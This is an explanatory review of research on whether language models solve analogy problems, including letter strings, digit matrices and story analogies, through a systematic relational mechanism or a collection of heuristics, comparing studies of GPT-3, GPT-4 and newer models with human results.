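# Do language models solve analogy problems with a systematic mechanism or a collection of heuristics?

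## Analogy problems and two explanations of how models solve them

In an analogy problem, the solver must find a relation in one set of items, called the source, and apply it to another set, called the target. Psychologists have used such problems to measure reasoning for about a century, because an analogy can hold even when the items in the two sets are entirely unlike each other.

Large language models, which are neural networks trained to predict the next piece of a text, now solve many analogy problems, and the first ones to do well had no training aimed at the task. Researchers disagree about how they do it. One explanation is that a model has a systematic mechanism that represents a relation separately from the things it connects and applies it to new material. The other is that a model has a collection of heuristics, narrower rules that happen to give the same answers most of the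 time. Both explanations predict mostly correct answers on ordinary problems, so a high score is only weak evidence for one over the other.

### Four kinds of problem

Much of the debate concerns four formats of analogy problem that *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022) tested on GPT-3 and college students. The paper's conclusion that GPT-3 matched or beat the students on most of them started much of the current dispute.

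The most familiar analogy problems are four-term verbal analogies. In love : hate :: rich : ?, the solver chooses between "poor" and "wealthy". The answer is "poor", because love and hate are opposites. A solver that looked only for the word closest to "rich" would choose "wealthy", which is nearly a synonym.

Letter-string analogies come from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. In one example, a b c d changes to a b c e, and the task is to change i j k l in the same way. The usual answer is i j k m, which replaces the last letter with its successor. The target can also have a different form from the source. If it is i i j j k k l l, the last pair of letters changes, which gives i i j j k k m m. Lewis and Mitchell (2024) point out in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* that these problems have no single correct answer. People mostly agree on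 one, and Webb and colleagues used their own intuitions to decide which answer to count as correct.

Digit matrices are a text version of Raven's Progressive Matrices, a visual intelligence test in which the solver completes a three-by-three grid. A simple one has the rows [3 5 7], [1 3 5] and [5 7 ?]. The digits rise by two along each row, so the missing digit is 9. Harder problems put several digits in each cell, with a separate rule for each position.

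In a story analogy, the solver has to recognize which of two stories is analogous to a source story. In one source story, a hunter shoots at a hawk and misses because his arrows have no feathers. The hawk offers him some of hers, and he promises never to shoot at hawks again. The solver then reads two stories about Zerdia, a small country that makes very good computers. In the first, a neighbour's badly aimed missiles miss Zerdia, Zerdia offers to sell the neighbour computers, and the neighbour promises not to attack again. In the second, Zerdia starts by selling the neighbour a computer in return for a promise not to attack, and the neighbour later uses it to guide the missiles that defeat Zerdia. Both stories contain an attack, a sale and a promise, but the first is the correct answer because only it has the same causes and effects as the hawk story.

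### Structure mapping

Most participants in the debate take their idea of analogy from the psychologist Dedre Gentner. In *Structure-Mapping* (1983), she described a person's knowledge of a situation as a set of objects and statements about them. An attribute describes one object, as in YELLOW(sun). A relation connects two or more objects, as in REVOLVES-AROUND(planet, sun). A higher-order relation connects whole statements, as when the sun's attraction CAUSES the planet to revolve.

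An analogy pairs each object b in the source with an object t in the target. Three rules then govern what carries over:

- Drop attributes: A(b₁) does not become A(t₁).
- Try to keep relations: R(b₁, b₂) becomes R(t₁, t₂).
- Where there is a choice among relations, prefer those that higher-order relations tie into a system.

Gentner's main example is the comparison of the atom to the solar system, in which the nucleus corresponds to the sun and the electron to a planet. People conclude that the electron revolves around the nucleus and that the nucleus is more massive, but not that the nucleus is yellow. They also don't conclude that the nucleus is hotter than the electron, even though "hotter than" has the same form as "more massive than". Gentner's explanation is that mass, attraction, distance and revolution belong to a system in which a change in one forces a change in another, while temperature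 is not part of that system. She called this preference for connected relations the systematicity principle.

In an encyclopedia entry four decades later, *Analogy* (2025), Gentner reports general agreement that people align similar relations and match objects by the roles they play. Each object can have only one match, so if the hawk is Zerdia, it cannot also be the neighbour. Every object in the wrong Zerdia story has a match, but the story fails on this account because the causal links between the events do not line up.

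The rules refer only to the form of the statements, not their content. This makes the theory a useful standard for language models, since a process of this kind should work as well on atoms as on hawks. Critics have also attacked the theory for this reliance on form. Mitchell (2021), in *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence*, objects that the Structure-Mapping Engine, the computer program based on the theory, starts from descriptions that someone has already divided into objects, attributes and relations. Real concepts are hard to divide this way. "Bridge" could be an object, an attribute of the Golden Gate, or a relation between two shores, depending on the analogy.

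*Conceptual Slippage and Analogy-Making* (Hofstadter and Mitchell, 1988) describes Copycat, a program that builds its own descriptions of letter strings while it looks for correspondences between them. A partial correspondence can therefore change what Copycat treats as a unit, for example from a single letter to a pair of letters.

Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues (2024) argue in *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning* that neither program handles open-ended concepts from ordinary life. In one of their problems, "horse" is paired with four asterisks, "ant" with six exclamation marks and "chicken" with two exclamation marks, and the solver has to supply the symbols for "human". The answer is two asterisks, because the number of symbols gives the number of legs and the asterisk marks a mammal. The solver must pick out those two facts from everything one might know about a horse. Language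 models can at least attempt such problems, which is one reason cognitive scientists are interested in these models.

### What would count as a systematic mechanism

A language model contains no explicit list of statements like REVOLVES-AROUND(planet, sun), so nobody can check it directly against Gentner's rules. Webb and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 has relational representations at all and whether it performs anything like mapping. To test these questions, we need to define what would count as a positive answer, and four requirements seem reasonable.

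1. The model represents the relation apart from the items. Some internal state stands for "the last element gives way to its successor", and it is the same state whether the source was a b c d or m n o p.
2. The model assigns items to roles. In i j k l it treats l as the last element, the counterpart of d. In a matrix with several digits per cell, it keeps track of which digit follows which rule; a solver that knew every rule but mixed up the positions would still get the answer wrong.
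3. The same computation serves different contents. If a b c changes to a b d, then "cold cool warm" changes to "cold cool hot", and the model gets there by the process it uses for letters, without a separate routine for temperatures.
4. The represented relation causes the answer. If an experimenter could replace "successor" with "predecessor" inside the model and leave the text of the problem alone, the answer to i j k l should change from i j k m to i j k k.

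The causal requirement, which does not come from structure mapping, is needed because neural networks contain a lot of information that does not affect a given answer. Finding a relation inside a model therefore does not prove that the model used it.

A model could meet all four requirements without reasoning as people do. Webb and colleagues themselves raised the possibility that GPT-3 uses a single parallel process to solve problems that people solve in steps. Musker and colleagues draw a related distinction between a how-possibly explanation of human analogy, which shows one way people could solve analogies, and a how-actually explanation, which shows how they do solve them. A model that meets all four requirements could still offer only a how-possibly explanation.

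### Heuristics, shortcuts and recall

A heuristic is a narrow rule, tied to particular features of the input, that often but not always gives the right answer. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues, 2026) defines the term formally for a different task, deciding which of two quantities is larger. A rule is a heuristic if it disagrees with the correct rule on at least one pair of quantities. For example, "choose the larger number" is a heuristic because it gives the wrong answer for 110 cm and 1.2 m.

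One heuristic for digit matrices is to find the step between the two digits in the last row and repeat it. This solves the matrix above, where 5 and 7 lead to 9, without using the first two rows. But it fails when the rows are 6 2 4, then 2 4 6, then 4 6 and a blank. Each row contains the same three digits in a different order, so the answer is 2, while the heuristic gives 8.

A collection of heuristics is a set of such rules whose outputs together determine the answer. Sasaki and colleagues write it as a weighted sum of cues, each of which favours one answer or the other. They call it a "bag of heuristics", a term also used in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024), a study of how language models do arithmetic. A large collection can be very accurate, since one rule may work where another fails.

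Some heuristics, called shortcuts, reach the expected answer without using the relation the problem is meant to test. Mitchell describes a clear example involving RAVEN, a large set of computer-generated matrix puzzles with eight answer options each. Its makers produced the seven wrong options by altering one attribute of the right one, such as its shape or shading. The right option therefore had the most common value of every attribute, and a majority vote among the options would find it. Another group trained a neural network on the options alone, without the matrix, so it had no access to the relation. It scored about 90%, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

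A model may also solve a problem by recall, reproducing an answer it saw during training without using any rule. Gentner's 2025 entry treats this as a key question about the GPT results. Testing models on new problems controls for recall fairly well. Webb and colleagues wrote the digit matrices for their study, so those items cannot have been in GPT-3's training data. New problems do not rule out heuristics, however, because a heuristic applies to any new problem that has the right features.

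A model could also fall between the two explanations. Sasaki and colleagues note that heuristics and exact computation may coexist in one model, and a model might well use a general process for common relations and a cruder one for rare relations. A mechanism can also be only partly abstract. *The Curious Case of Analogies* (2025) presents evidence that language models encode relations, but that applying a relation to new items is often as much of a bottleneck as encoding it. A model that encodes a relation but struggles to apply it would meet the requirement about representation but not the others.

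Even the distinction between heuristics and an exact method can be unclear. When comparing 110 cm with 1.2 m, the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of the numbers is about 1.96, and that of the ratio of the units is −2. Judging by either cue alone is a heuristic. Adding them gives the correct rule, because the sum, here −0.04, is negative exactly when the second quantity is larger. But if the model registers only the sign of each cue, the two cancel and it cannot tell which quantity is larger. So knowing which cues a model uses is not enough to determine whether its method is systematic. That also depends on how much information each cue carries and how the model combines them.

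### One problem solved both ways

Suppose a model is given the source a b c d → a b c e and the target q r s t. A systematic solver compares the two source strings, finds that the last element was replaced by its successor, identifies t as the last element of the target, looks up the successor of t, and answers q r s u. A heuristic solver might only detect that the end of the string changed, then copy the target with the next letter of the familiar alphabet in the last place, which also gives q r s u.

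Distinguishing the two explanations requires a variant problem, which looks different but can be solved with the same relation. Lewis and Mitchell gave models fictional alphabets, including one that swaps b and u, so it begins a u c d and later runs q r s t b v. In this alphabet the successor of t is b, so replacing the last letter of q r s t with its successor gives q r s b. A model relying on the ordinary alphabet would still answer q r s u.

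| Alphabet | Source | Target | Answer from the relation | Answer from alphabet habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | a b c d → a b c e | q r s t | q r s u | q r s u |
| b and u exchanged | a u c d → a u c e | i j k l | i j k m | i j k m |
| b and u exchanged | a u c d → a u c e | q r s t | q r s b | q r s u |

In the middle row, the alphabet is altered, but m still follows l, so the answer is the same as with the ordinary alphabet. A test variant can distinguish between the two explanations only if they predict different answers.

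Even the last row is inconclusive. A solver that fully grasps the relation might lose its place in the unfamiliar alphabet and answer wrongly. It would then have failed to meet an auxiliary demand, an ability the test requires besides the one it is meant to measure. A solver could also reach the correct answer, q r s b, with the rule "find the last letter in the printed list and copy whatever comes after it", which is narrow and would be useless on "cold cool warm".

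The best models now rarely fail tests of this type. In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) gave five models letter-string problems in a thoroughly scrambled alphabet. GPT-5.4 got 99.17% right when the strings used neighbouring letters and 97.33% when they used every second letter, though GLM-5.3 got only 29.50% on the latter. Identifying the process behind the answers requires examining the models' internals, because, as Long and colleagues note, this kind of accuracy does not reveal it.

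### The parts of a language model

Nearly all the models in this debate are transformers, and researchers who have a transformer's files can inspect every stage of its computation. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. In a string written with spaces, such as a b c d, each letter is usually one token. Each token enters the model as a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers.

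These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer computes an update from the vectors and adds it to them. The vector at a given layer and token position is called an activation, and researchers study activations to find what the model has computed by that stage. After the last layer, the model converts the activation at the final position into a probability for every token that could come next. It picks one token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process. A model that writes out its reasoning before answering can therefore spread one solution over thousands of passes through the layers.

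A layer has two kinds of parts. Attention heads move information from earlier token positions to the current one. From each activation a head computes three shorter vectors, called the query, the key and the value. It compares the query q at the current position i with the key k at each position j up to and including i, and turns the results into weights that sum to one:

w(i, j) = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

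Here d is the dimension of the key vectors, and the sum in the denominator runs over the same positions. The head then averages the value vectors using these weights and adds a transformed version of the result to the current activation. For example, a head could give nearly all its weight to the last letter of the source and move information about that letter to the position where the model produces its answer.

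Webb and colleagues thought two features of this operation might matter for analogy. First, it relies on similarity between vectors, as many cognitive models of mapping do. Second, it uses one vector, the key, to find a position and then retrieves another, the value. They call this "arguably a form of variable binding", which means attaching a particular item to an abstract role. Some later work has looked for attention heads that do this with the roles in a pattern.

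Multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers process each token position separately, without moving information between positions. Each layer contains thousands of units called neurons. A neuron becomes active when the incoming activation fits a certain pattern, and it then adds its own fixed vector to the activation, in proportion to how active it is. Such a unit could act as a heuristic, with the pattern as the condition and the added vector as a push towards certain answers. Nikankin and colleagues describe the heuristics they found in arithmetic at the level of individual neurons. But the type of component doesn't determine whether a mechanism is heuristic or systematic, because an attention head can implement a crude copying habit and MLP layers can take part in a fully general computation.

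Researchers examine these parts with three basic tools. One is the probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some property from activations, such as whether the source shows a successor or a predecessor change. If the probe succeeds on new problems, the activations contain that information, though the model may not use it.

Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in an activation. The experimenter runs the model on two problems, replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from the other, and observes how the output changes. If a patch from a predecessor problem changes the model's answer from i j k m to i j k k, the activation carries information that helps determine which relation the model applies.

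Ablation disables part of a model, often by setting that part's output to zero or to an average value, to test whether performance depends on it. If accuracy drops, the model needed the part for the task, but perhaps only for something as basic as telling where one string ends and the next begins.

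## Tests with altered problems

Webb and colleagues gave the same problems to GPT-3 and to undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles. They used text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on human feedback. Forty students solved digit matrices, 57 solved letter strings, 57 solved verbal analogies and 54 compared stories. GPT-3 received no worked examples (a condition called zero-shot) and, on the digit matrices, no instruction.

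The paper reports the comparison as odds ratios, where the odds are the chance of a correct answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. GPT-3's odds were 1.88 times the students' when it wrote the missing cell of a matrix, 6.27 times when it chose from a list of answers, and 1.76 times on letter strings. The students' scores varied widely, and one student solved every matrix. The students did better than GPT-3 on the stories, though GPT-3 still scored above chance.

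GPT-3 also tended to fail where the students failed. Across problem types, its accuracy correlated with theirs at 0.39 for matrices and 0.70 for letter strings, which Webb and colleagues took as a sign of a human-like mapping process. But the features that made problems harder for the students reduced GPT-3's odds of success much more. Including a rule by which digits rise or fall in steps multiplied the students' odds by 0.41 and GPT-3's by 0.07. Some matrices have a logic rule, under which one cell combines the digits of two others, as in [1], [3], [1 3]. When the matching digits were not aligned, the students' odds were multiplied by 0.52 and GPT-3's by 0.06.

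OpenAI later withdrew this version of GPT-3, so nobody can rerun the original experiment exactly. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models: A Replication with Open-weights Alternatives* (De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli, 2025) repeated three of the four formats with Mixtral-8x7B, whose weights anyone can download. It used the original matrices and letter strings, and a larger set of stories to get enough data for the statistics. The effects on matrices and stories were in the same direction as in the original experiment and were again significant. Mixtral did not beat people on letter strings, the format that most of the later dispute is about.

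### A shuffled alphabet

Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, objected that nobody could call GPT-3's performance zero-shot without knowing what was in its training data. Web pages discuss letter-string problems, and when Hodel and West asked ChatGPT for an example of such a problem, it gave several. They called this evidence circumstantial because ChatGPT had more training data than GPT-3. They also offered a simpler explanation for the pattern of errors that GPT-3 shares with people. People write down fewer solutions to problems they find hard, so fewer of those solutions end up in a model's training data.

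One study tested GPT-3 on less familiar letter-string problems by making two changes. It used a shuffled alphabet, printed above each problem, and a step of two letters instead of one. The new alphabet began x y l k w b f z t n. In one problem, x y l k becomes x y l b, because b comes two places after k, so t n j r should become t n j a.

GPT-3 solved fewer than 10% of these problems for four of the six types of change: extending a sequence, replacing the last letter with a later one, replacing the first letter with an earlier one, and repairing a sequence that contains a wrong letter. It scored roughly as well as on the original problems for the other two types, removing a repeated letter and sorting letters into order. Hodel and West point out that these two types only require deleting or rearranging letters already given in the problem. The 121 University of Washington students who took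 the same test did about as well as on the original problems.

Since this experiment made both changes at once, Hodel and West also ran the shuffled alphabet with one-letter steps. GPT-3 kept at least 30% of its original accuracy on every problem type except replacing the first letter, and they concluded that it could process the new format. But 30% is a low threshold, because a model that keeps only that much has lost most of its accuracy to the shuffling alone.

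The original study's first author had seen the GPT-3 results before the student experiment and expected people to find the altered problems much harder too, but the Washington students did not. People's scores on such problems depend on who takes the test, however. Long and colleagues report that when Webb and colleagues later gave the two-step problems to paid participants online, the average was only 51.5%. Hodel and West themselves doubt that comparisons with people can settle whether language models can reason about new problems. Adults would presumably outscore children on these tests, but nobody would conclude from this that children cannot reason about new problems.

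### More kinds of change

Lewis and Mitchell tested a wider range of alterations. They began with letter strings in a 2024 conference paper, *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, and later added matrices and stories. For the letter strings, they reordered 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, with seven different alphabets at each level, and also made up alphabets of symbols. They gave the problems to GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and 263 people recruited online. They tried three prompt wordings and kept Hodel and West's, which worked best for the models.

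In the simplest problems, the target differs from the source only in its letters. Other problems also change the form, for example by doubling each letter, reversing the string or switching from letters to numbers. The table shows accuracy averaged over all the alphabets.

| Changes of form | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 48.8% | 35.0% | 45.2% |
| One | 35.8% | 33.3% | 17.5% | 27.1% |
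| Two | 31.7% | 19.4% | 13.1% | 21.9% |
| Three | 26.0% | 16.0% | 7.8% | 19.5% |

The main result appears on the simplest problems, where people did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models did worse with altered alphabets and worst with symbols. The averages in the top row obscure this pattern. It is weaker lower in the table, where people also failed most of the problems.

Some of the comparisons are uneven. GPT-3 seems nearly to match people when there is one change of form, but its score there leaves out the symbol problems, which were very hard for people. OpenAI had withdrawn the model before Lewis and Mitchell could run them. The simplest symbol problems also covered only two of the six types, replacing a letter with its successor or its predecessor. Both require using the order of the new alphabet, unlike removing a repeated letter. This harder mix may explain part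 of the models' extra drop on symbols, although people faced the same mix and coped.

Lewis and Mitchell then sorted samples of wrong answers, about 160 from each of GPT-3 and GPT-4 and 184 from people. Of the human errors, 39% followed a different rule that also fits the source. For instance, given a b c d → a b c e and i j k l, someone might answer i j k e by replacing the last letter with e. The same was true of 22% of GPT-4's errors and 6% of GPT-3's. Just under a third of the models' errors came from applying a rule that did not fit the source, compared with 15% of people's. Some of the models' mistakes came from using the ordinary alphabet in place of the printed one, which shows that they sometimes relied on alphabet habit. Very few people made that mistake. The paper does not report how often the models made it, so it is unclear how much of the drop this habit explains.

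Lewis and Mitchell made two changes to the matrices and tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and 301 people on them. One change moved the blank from the bottom right corner, where it had always been, to a random cell. For example, a solver might have to fill in the 6 missing from the rows 2 5 6, 5 _ 2 and 6 2 5. The other change replaced the digits with symbols. For this version, they left out the matrices in which digits rise or fall, because the symbols have no order.

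The story tests used 18 problems and 245 people. Lewis and Mitchell had noticed in the original data that GPT-4 was right on 16 of the 18 problems when the correct story came first, but on only 11 when it came second. They repeated the test in both orders. They also rewrote the correct stories, many of which followed the source almost sentence by sentence. In one source story, a mule sees some pears, suspects they are rotten, decides to get some to find out, and cannot reach them. In the correct match, a girl sees some records, suspects they are bad, decides to buy them to find out, and cannot afford them. The wrong match has the same girl and records, but its sentences do not parallel the mule's story. A solver could therefore pick the right story from its phrasing without following the causes and effects.

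| Problem | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Matrices, original | 71.5% | 81.0% |
| Matrices, blank moved | 77.1% | 47.7% |
| Matrices, symbols for digits | 70.4% | 79.2% |
| Stories, correct answer first | 78% | 100% |
| Stories, correct answer second | 78% | 72% |
| Stories, original wording | 78% | 86% |
| Stories, correct answer reworded | 70% | 72% |

Moving the blank lowered GPT-4's accuracy by about 33 percentage points and GPT-3.5's by almost exactly the same amount. When Lewis and Mitchell asked where the blank was, GPT-4 answered correctly for all nine positions, so it had not misread the layout. GPT-3.5 answered correctly for only six. One possible explanation for the drop is that when the blank comes last, the answer is the next item in the text, which is what language models learn to predict. If so, the high scores on the original matrices partly measured skill at continuing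 a sequence. Lewis and Mitchell recorded only the models' answers, so they could not check this.

Answer order also has a large effect on GPT-4, which appeared in two separate runs. The effect of rewording is much less certain. GPT-4 gave 31 correct answers out of 36 before the rewording and 26 after it. People also did worse, so the similar phrasing had apparently been helping both. With only 18 stories, Lewis and Mitchell could not tell whether GPT-4's performance fell more than people's did.

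The models' robustness depended heavily on the kind of change. Using symbols barely affected GPT-4's performance on matrices but greatly reduced it on letter strings, probably because the symbol matrices could be solved without knowing any order, while the letter strings depended on the order of a list the model had just been shown. This explanation also fits GPT-3's steady performance on removing repeated letters in Hodel and West's test. If the models had only been recalling similar problems from training, the symbol matrices should have been difficult too, since they were just as unfamiliar. The explanation does not account for the effect of moving the blank, which involves no new order but still caused one of the largest drops in performance.

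### The counting explanation

Webb and colleagues answered both sets of critics in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2025, first posted in 2024). They argued that the problems with shuffled alphabets also test counting, which language models do badly. To see how far a letter has moved in an unfamiliar alphabet, a solver has to count along the list to find each letter's position.

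They tested this by letting GPT-4 write and run computer code, using Hodel and West's shuffled alphabet with steps of one and two letters. For comparison, 99 people solved one-step problems and 97 others solved two-step problems. GPT-4 had four conditions:

- When it had to give only the answer, it got 21.7% right.
- When it wrote out its reasoning first, a method called chain-of-thought, it did better but stayed well below people.
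- When it could run code, its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from people's.
- When it had the code tool but instructions not to use it, it got 22.5% right.

The 2024 version did not include the chain-of-thought condition or the no-code control. There, GPT-4 without code had to answer at once, while GPT-4 with code could reason at length, and the experimenters asked it again whenever it did not give a definite answer. Any of these differences could have caused the improvement with code. The added conditions show that reasoning in words accounts for some of it and that running code accounts for more.

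In one example from the 2024 supplement, the source was q a h v → q a h m, and the target was k w b f. GPT-4 wrote a short program to look up the letters' positions in the printed alphabet, counting from zero. The positions were 12, 13, 14, 15 for the first string and 12, 13, 14, 17 for the second. GPT-4 then stated in words that the rule was to keep the first three letters and move the last one forward two places. A second program applied the rule to f, in position 6, and returned t, in position 8. Nobody had told GPT-4 to use code or to pay attention to positions.

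The supplement also lists the errors by type, which shows that GPT-4's results varied widely between types. With code, it solved 70 of 120 problems (58%). It solved 19 of 20 when the last letter had to change to a later one and 18 of 20 when it had to remove a repeated letter, but only 6 of the 20 sorting problems and none of the 20 that required repairing a sequence. The problems that required extending a sequence best support the counting explanation. GPT-4 solved all ten when the step was one, but only one of ten when the step was two. In the nine failures, it assumed the step was one instead of running code to measure it, as it had in the one it solved.

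Many of the other errors followed a different but defensible rule. In one sorting problem, x k l y w becomes x y l k w, and the target is h r q a j. Sorting the target by the printed alphabet gives j r q a h. But swapping the second and fourth letters also fits the source, and gives h a q r j. Webb and colleagues found that 38% of GPT-4's errors in the published experiment followed a valid alternative rule, close to the 39% that Lewis and Mitchell had found among people. In the 2024 data, 16 of the 20 failed repairs followed such a rule. So even when GPT-4 erred, it had often found a rule that fitted the source, though usually a less abstract one than the intended rule.

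Webb and colleagues also addressed the concern that Hodel and West's problems were in the training data. When GPT-4 could use code, it did about as well on a newly shuffled alphabet as on the original shuffled one. Without code, an older version of GPT-4, whose training data ended before those problems appeared online, did about as badly as the newer version.

Lewis and Mitchell reject the premise that the problems require counting. They say a solver needs to know only what "next" and "previous" mean in the alphabet given, not that b is the sixth letter and p the twenty-first. They add that Hofstadter designed letter-string problems to keep arithmetic out of the task, so a solution that turns letters into numbers misses the point of the task. Webb and colleagues reply that people also solve unfamiliar problems by recasting them in a familiar form, and that GPT-4 did so without being told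 to.

### Finding the next letter and measuring a distance

Each side has a measurement that seems to support its case. Lewis and Mitchell asked the models which letter came after or before a given one in each new alphabet. GPT-4 named the next letter correctly every time, including in the symbol alphabets, and the previous one at least 97% of the time. GPT-3 did worse, naming the next letter correctly 82% of the time when the alterations had moved one of the two letters involved. Webb and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the interval between two letters, which ranged from two places back to two places forward. It was right only 10.8% of the time, less often than if it had guessed at random within that range.

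Both results can hold because the tasks are different. A model can name the letter after t by finding t in the printed list and copying the next letter. It has to do more to give the interval between t and another letter, because it must locate both and convert the gap into a number with the right sign. The studies also used different releases of GPT-4, and most of Lewis and Mitchell's alphabets kept many letters in their usual places. Those familiar positions are probably not the main reason for the discrepancy, since GPT-4 also had a perfect score on the symbol alphabets, where nothing was familiar.

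A letter-string problem can involve both abilities. The solver has to recognize how the last letter changed in the source and then make the same change in the target. Recognizing a two-letter step takes some measurement of distance, so the counting explanation is convincing there. To recognize a one-letter step, the solver only has to look up the letter after d, for example, and see that it is e. GPT-4 performs this lookup almost perfectly when asked, yet it solved fewer than half of Lewis and Mitchell's simplest problems, which had one-letter steps. It could find the next letter but often did not use that ability to recognize the change in the source.

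Whether this is a failure of analogy depends on which steps count as analogical reasoning. Webb and colleagues treat finding positions as a preparatory step that "must be performed to generate the inputs to analogical reasoning". Lewis and Mitchell treat recognizing succession in an unfamiliar list as the abstraction they wanted to test. A model that can recognize a successor only in the ordinary alphabet does not represent succession separately from the letters, which favours Lewis and Mitchell's reading on one-step problems.

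In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?*, Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2026), including Mitchell, gave short letter-string problems, such as a b → a c, g h → ?, to 62 adults, about 40 children aged seven to nine, and four models. Each problem came in the Latin alphabet, the Greek alphabet and an invented list of symbols. Adults scored between 88% and 91% in all three, and children between 62% and 67%. GPT-4o fell from 85% in Latin to 63% in Greek and 48% with symbols. Claude 3.5 fell from 68% to 62% to 46%, and Llama 3.1 from 79% to 74% to 27%. The smallest model, Gemma 2, scored 14% with symbols. The models could write at most ten tokens per answer, so they had no room to reason in words.

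Stevenson and colleagues also had the models name the letters one and two places before and after a given letter. All four did well with immediate neighbours and worse with letters two places away, which helps reconcile the earlier measurements. This explains why the models had trouble with the analogy that used a two-letter step, though people found that one harder too. But the letter-naming scores do not explain all the results. Claude 3.5 named letters about equally well in all three alphabets, yet it solved analogies less accurately from each alphabet to the next. The models were also good at naming the previous letter but did poorly on analogies that depended on it. When the rule was to repeat a letter, which does not require knowing the alphabet's order, they had no difficulty with Greek or symbols.

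Difficulty with counting is therefore a good explanation for failures on two-step problems but an incomplete one for failures on one-step problems. It can't explain the effects of moving the blank or changing the order of the stories, because those tests involved no counting.

### What the code condition shows about the model

The code experiment is good evidence against the claim that GPT-4 could solve only problems that closely resembled its training data. The program only looked up positions and moved along the list. GPT-4 itself identified positions as relevant, compared the two source strings, put the rule into words and applied it to the target. A model that had not identified the relation would have been unlikely to write that program.

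This result is weaker evidence of how GPT-4 produces an answer when it has no code to run. Once the program has converted the letters to numbers, the problem is to continue from 12, 13, 14, 15 → 12, 13, 14, 17, and number patterns of that kind are common in ordinary text. A heuristic for number sequences might be enough to solve it. Lewis and Mitchell observe that the code helped most on problems where the numbers form a familiar pattern and less on sorting and repairing, where they do not. Webb and colleagues did not try code on the symbol alphabets.

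GPT-4 also reaches the answer differently when it uses code. It writes out the positions and the rule as text, then reads them before continuing, so the relation is stated in a sentence. When it has to answer i j k l immediately, any representation of the relation must be in its activations, and its success with code does not show that such a representation exists. GPT-4 could use the same mechanism in both cases, or it could be systematic when it writes out the steps and rely on habits from the usual alphabet when it answers directly. The second possibility would explain why its score without code was so low.

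### Scores of newer models

Models that reason at length before answering have since done much better. Long and colleagues tested their five models on the benchmark from Webb and colleagues' reply, with 600 problems at each step size.

| Model | Steps of one | Steps of two |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
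| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

Four of the five models beat the 51.5% that people averaged on two-step problems in the earlier experiment. Even at its lowest reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 solved 89.3% of the one-step problems. These scores are strong evidence that language models can solve problems with a shuffled alphabet. They also support Webb and colleagues' view that GPT-4's failures need not reflect a general inability to solve analogies. However, a model that reasons in text can go through the alphabet letter by letter, doing for itself what the code did for GPT-4.

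The other models did poorly on the same two problem types as GPT-4 with code. On two-step problems that required repairing a sequence, Kimi-K3 scored 48%, GLM-5.3 7% and Qwen3.8-27B 3%, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro did worst on sorting, with 30%. When GPT-4 with code got these types wrong, many of its answers followed a valid alternative rule. Long and colleagues accepted only the expected answer, so some of these low scores may reflect a different reading of the source. They also used a single alphabet, from a problem set that had been public for some time, and did not repeat Webb and colleagues' check with a new alphabet.

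The closest comparison for matrices is *I-RAVEN-X* (Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues, 2025). It started from I-RAVEN, a corrected version of the RAVEN puzzles that stops solvers from finding the answer from the options alone, and wrote the puzzles out as numbers. It then lengthened each row from three panels to ten and raised the number of possible values from 10 to 1,000. The kinds of rules stayed the same, so a solver with a general grasp of them should still have been able to solve the puzzles.

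The change reduced accuracy most on attributes whose rule involved addition or subtraction. On those attributes, GPT-4 fell from 73.6% to 8.4% and Llama 3 from 45.0% to 0.4%. Two models that reason before answering lost much less accuracy. OpenAI's o3-mini fell from 86.1% to 60.1% and DeepSeek R1 from 74.8% to 65.8%. They also used many more tokens. GPT-4's answers averaged 21 tokens, while o3-mini used more than 19,000 on each of the longer puzzles.

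Camposampiero and colleagues then made the input noisy for the two reasoning models. They added as many as ten irrelevant attributes with random values, such as the background of a panel. Separately, they replaced each exact value with a set of probabilities that gave the true value a little over half the weight. With ten irrelevant attributes, o3-mini's accuracy on whole puzzles fell from 81.0% to 69.8% and R1's from 82.8% to 77.0%. With uncertain values, o3-mini scored 75.6% and R1 63.0%. With both changes, o3-mini fell to 17% and R1 to about 23%, not far above the 12.5% expected from guessing.

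This collapse is hard to interpret. With both changes, accuracy on the arithmetic attributes was only slightly lower than with the more damaging change alone, so the models had not suddenly lost the ability to add. Camposampiero and colleagues suggest that the longer prompts may have obscured the patterns, or that the models could not keep track of several uncertain values at once. They did not test people, who might also find such puzzles very difficult, and both models are much less capable than current ones. Neither this study nor the one by Long and colleagues repeated the moved blank or the reordered stories, the two changes that lowered GPT-4's accuracy in a way that counting cannot explain.

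## Tests that look for a particular shortcut

A drop in accuracy on altered problems shows that something in the original problems helped the model, but not what it was. Some researchers therefore start with a particular shortcut and work out which answers it would produce. They then write problems on which the shortcut gives a wrong answer, or problems on which only the shortcut can be used, and compare the scores with those on ordinary problems. The network that solved RAVEN puzzles from the answer options alone was tested on the second kind of problem.

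If a model scores well when only the shortcut is available, the shortcut is enough to get that score, but the model may still use another method when it sees the whole problem. If it scores well on problems where the shortcut fails, it has another method, though that could be a different shortcut. Wrong answers can help identify which shortcut a model uses, since each shortcut leads to particular mistakes.

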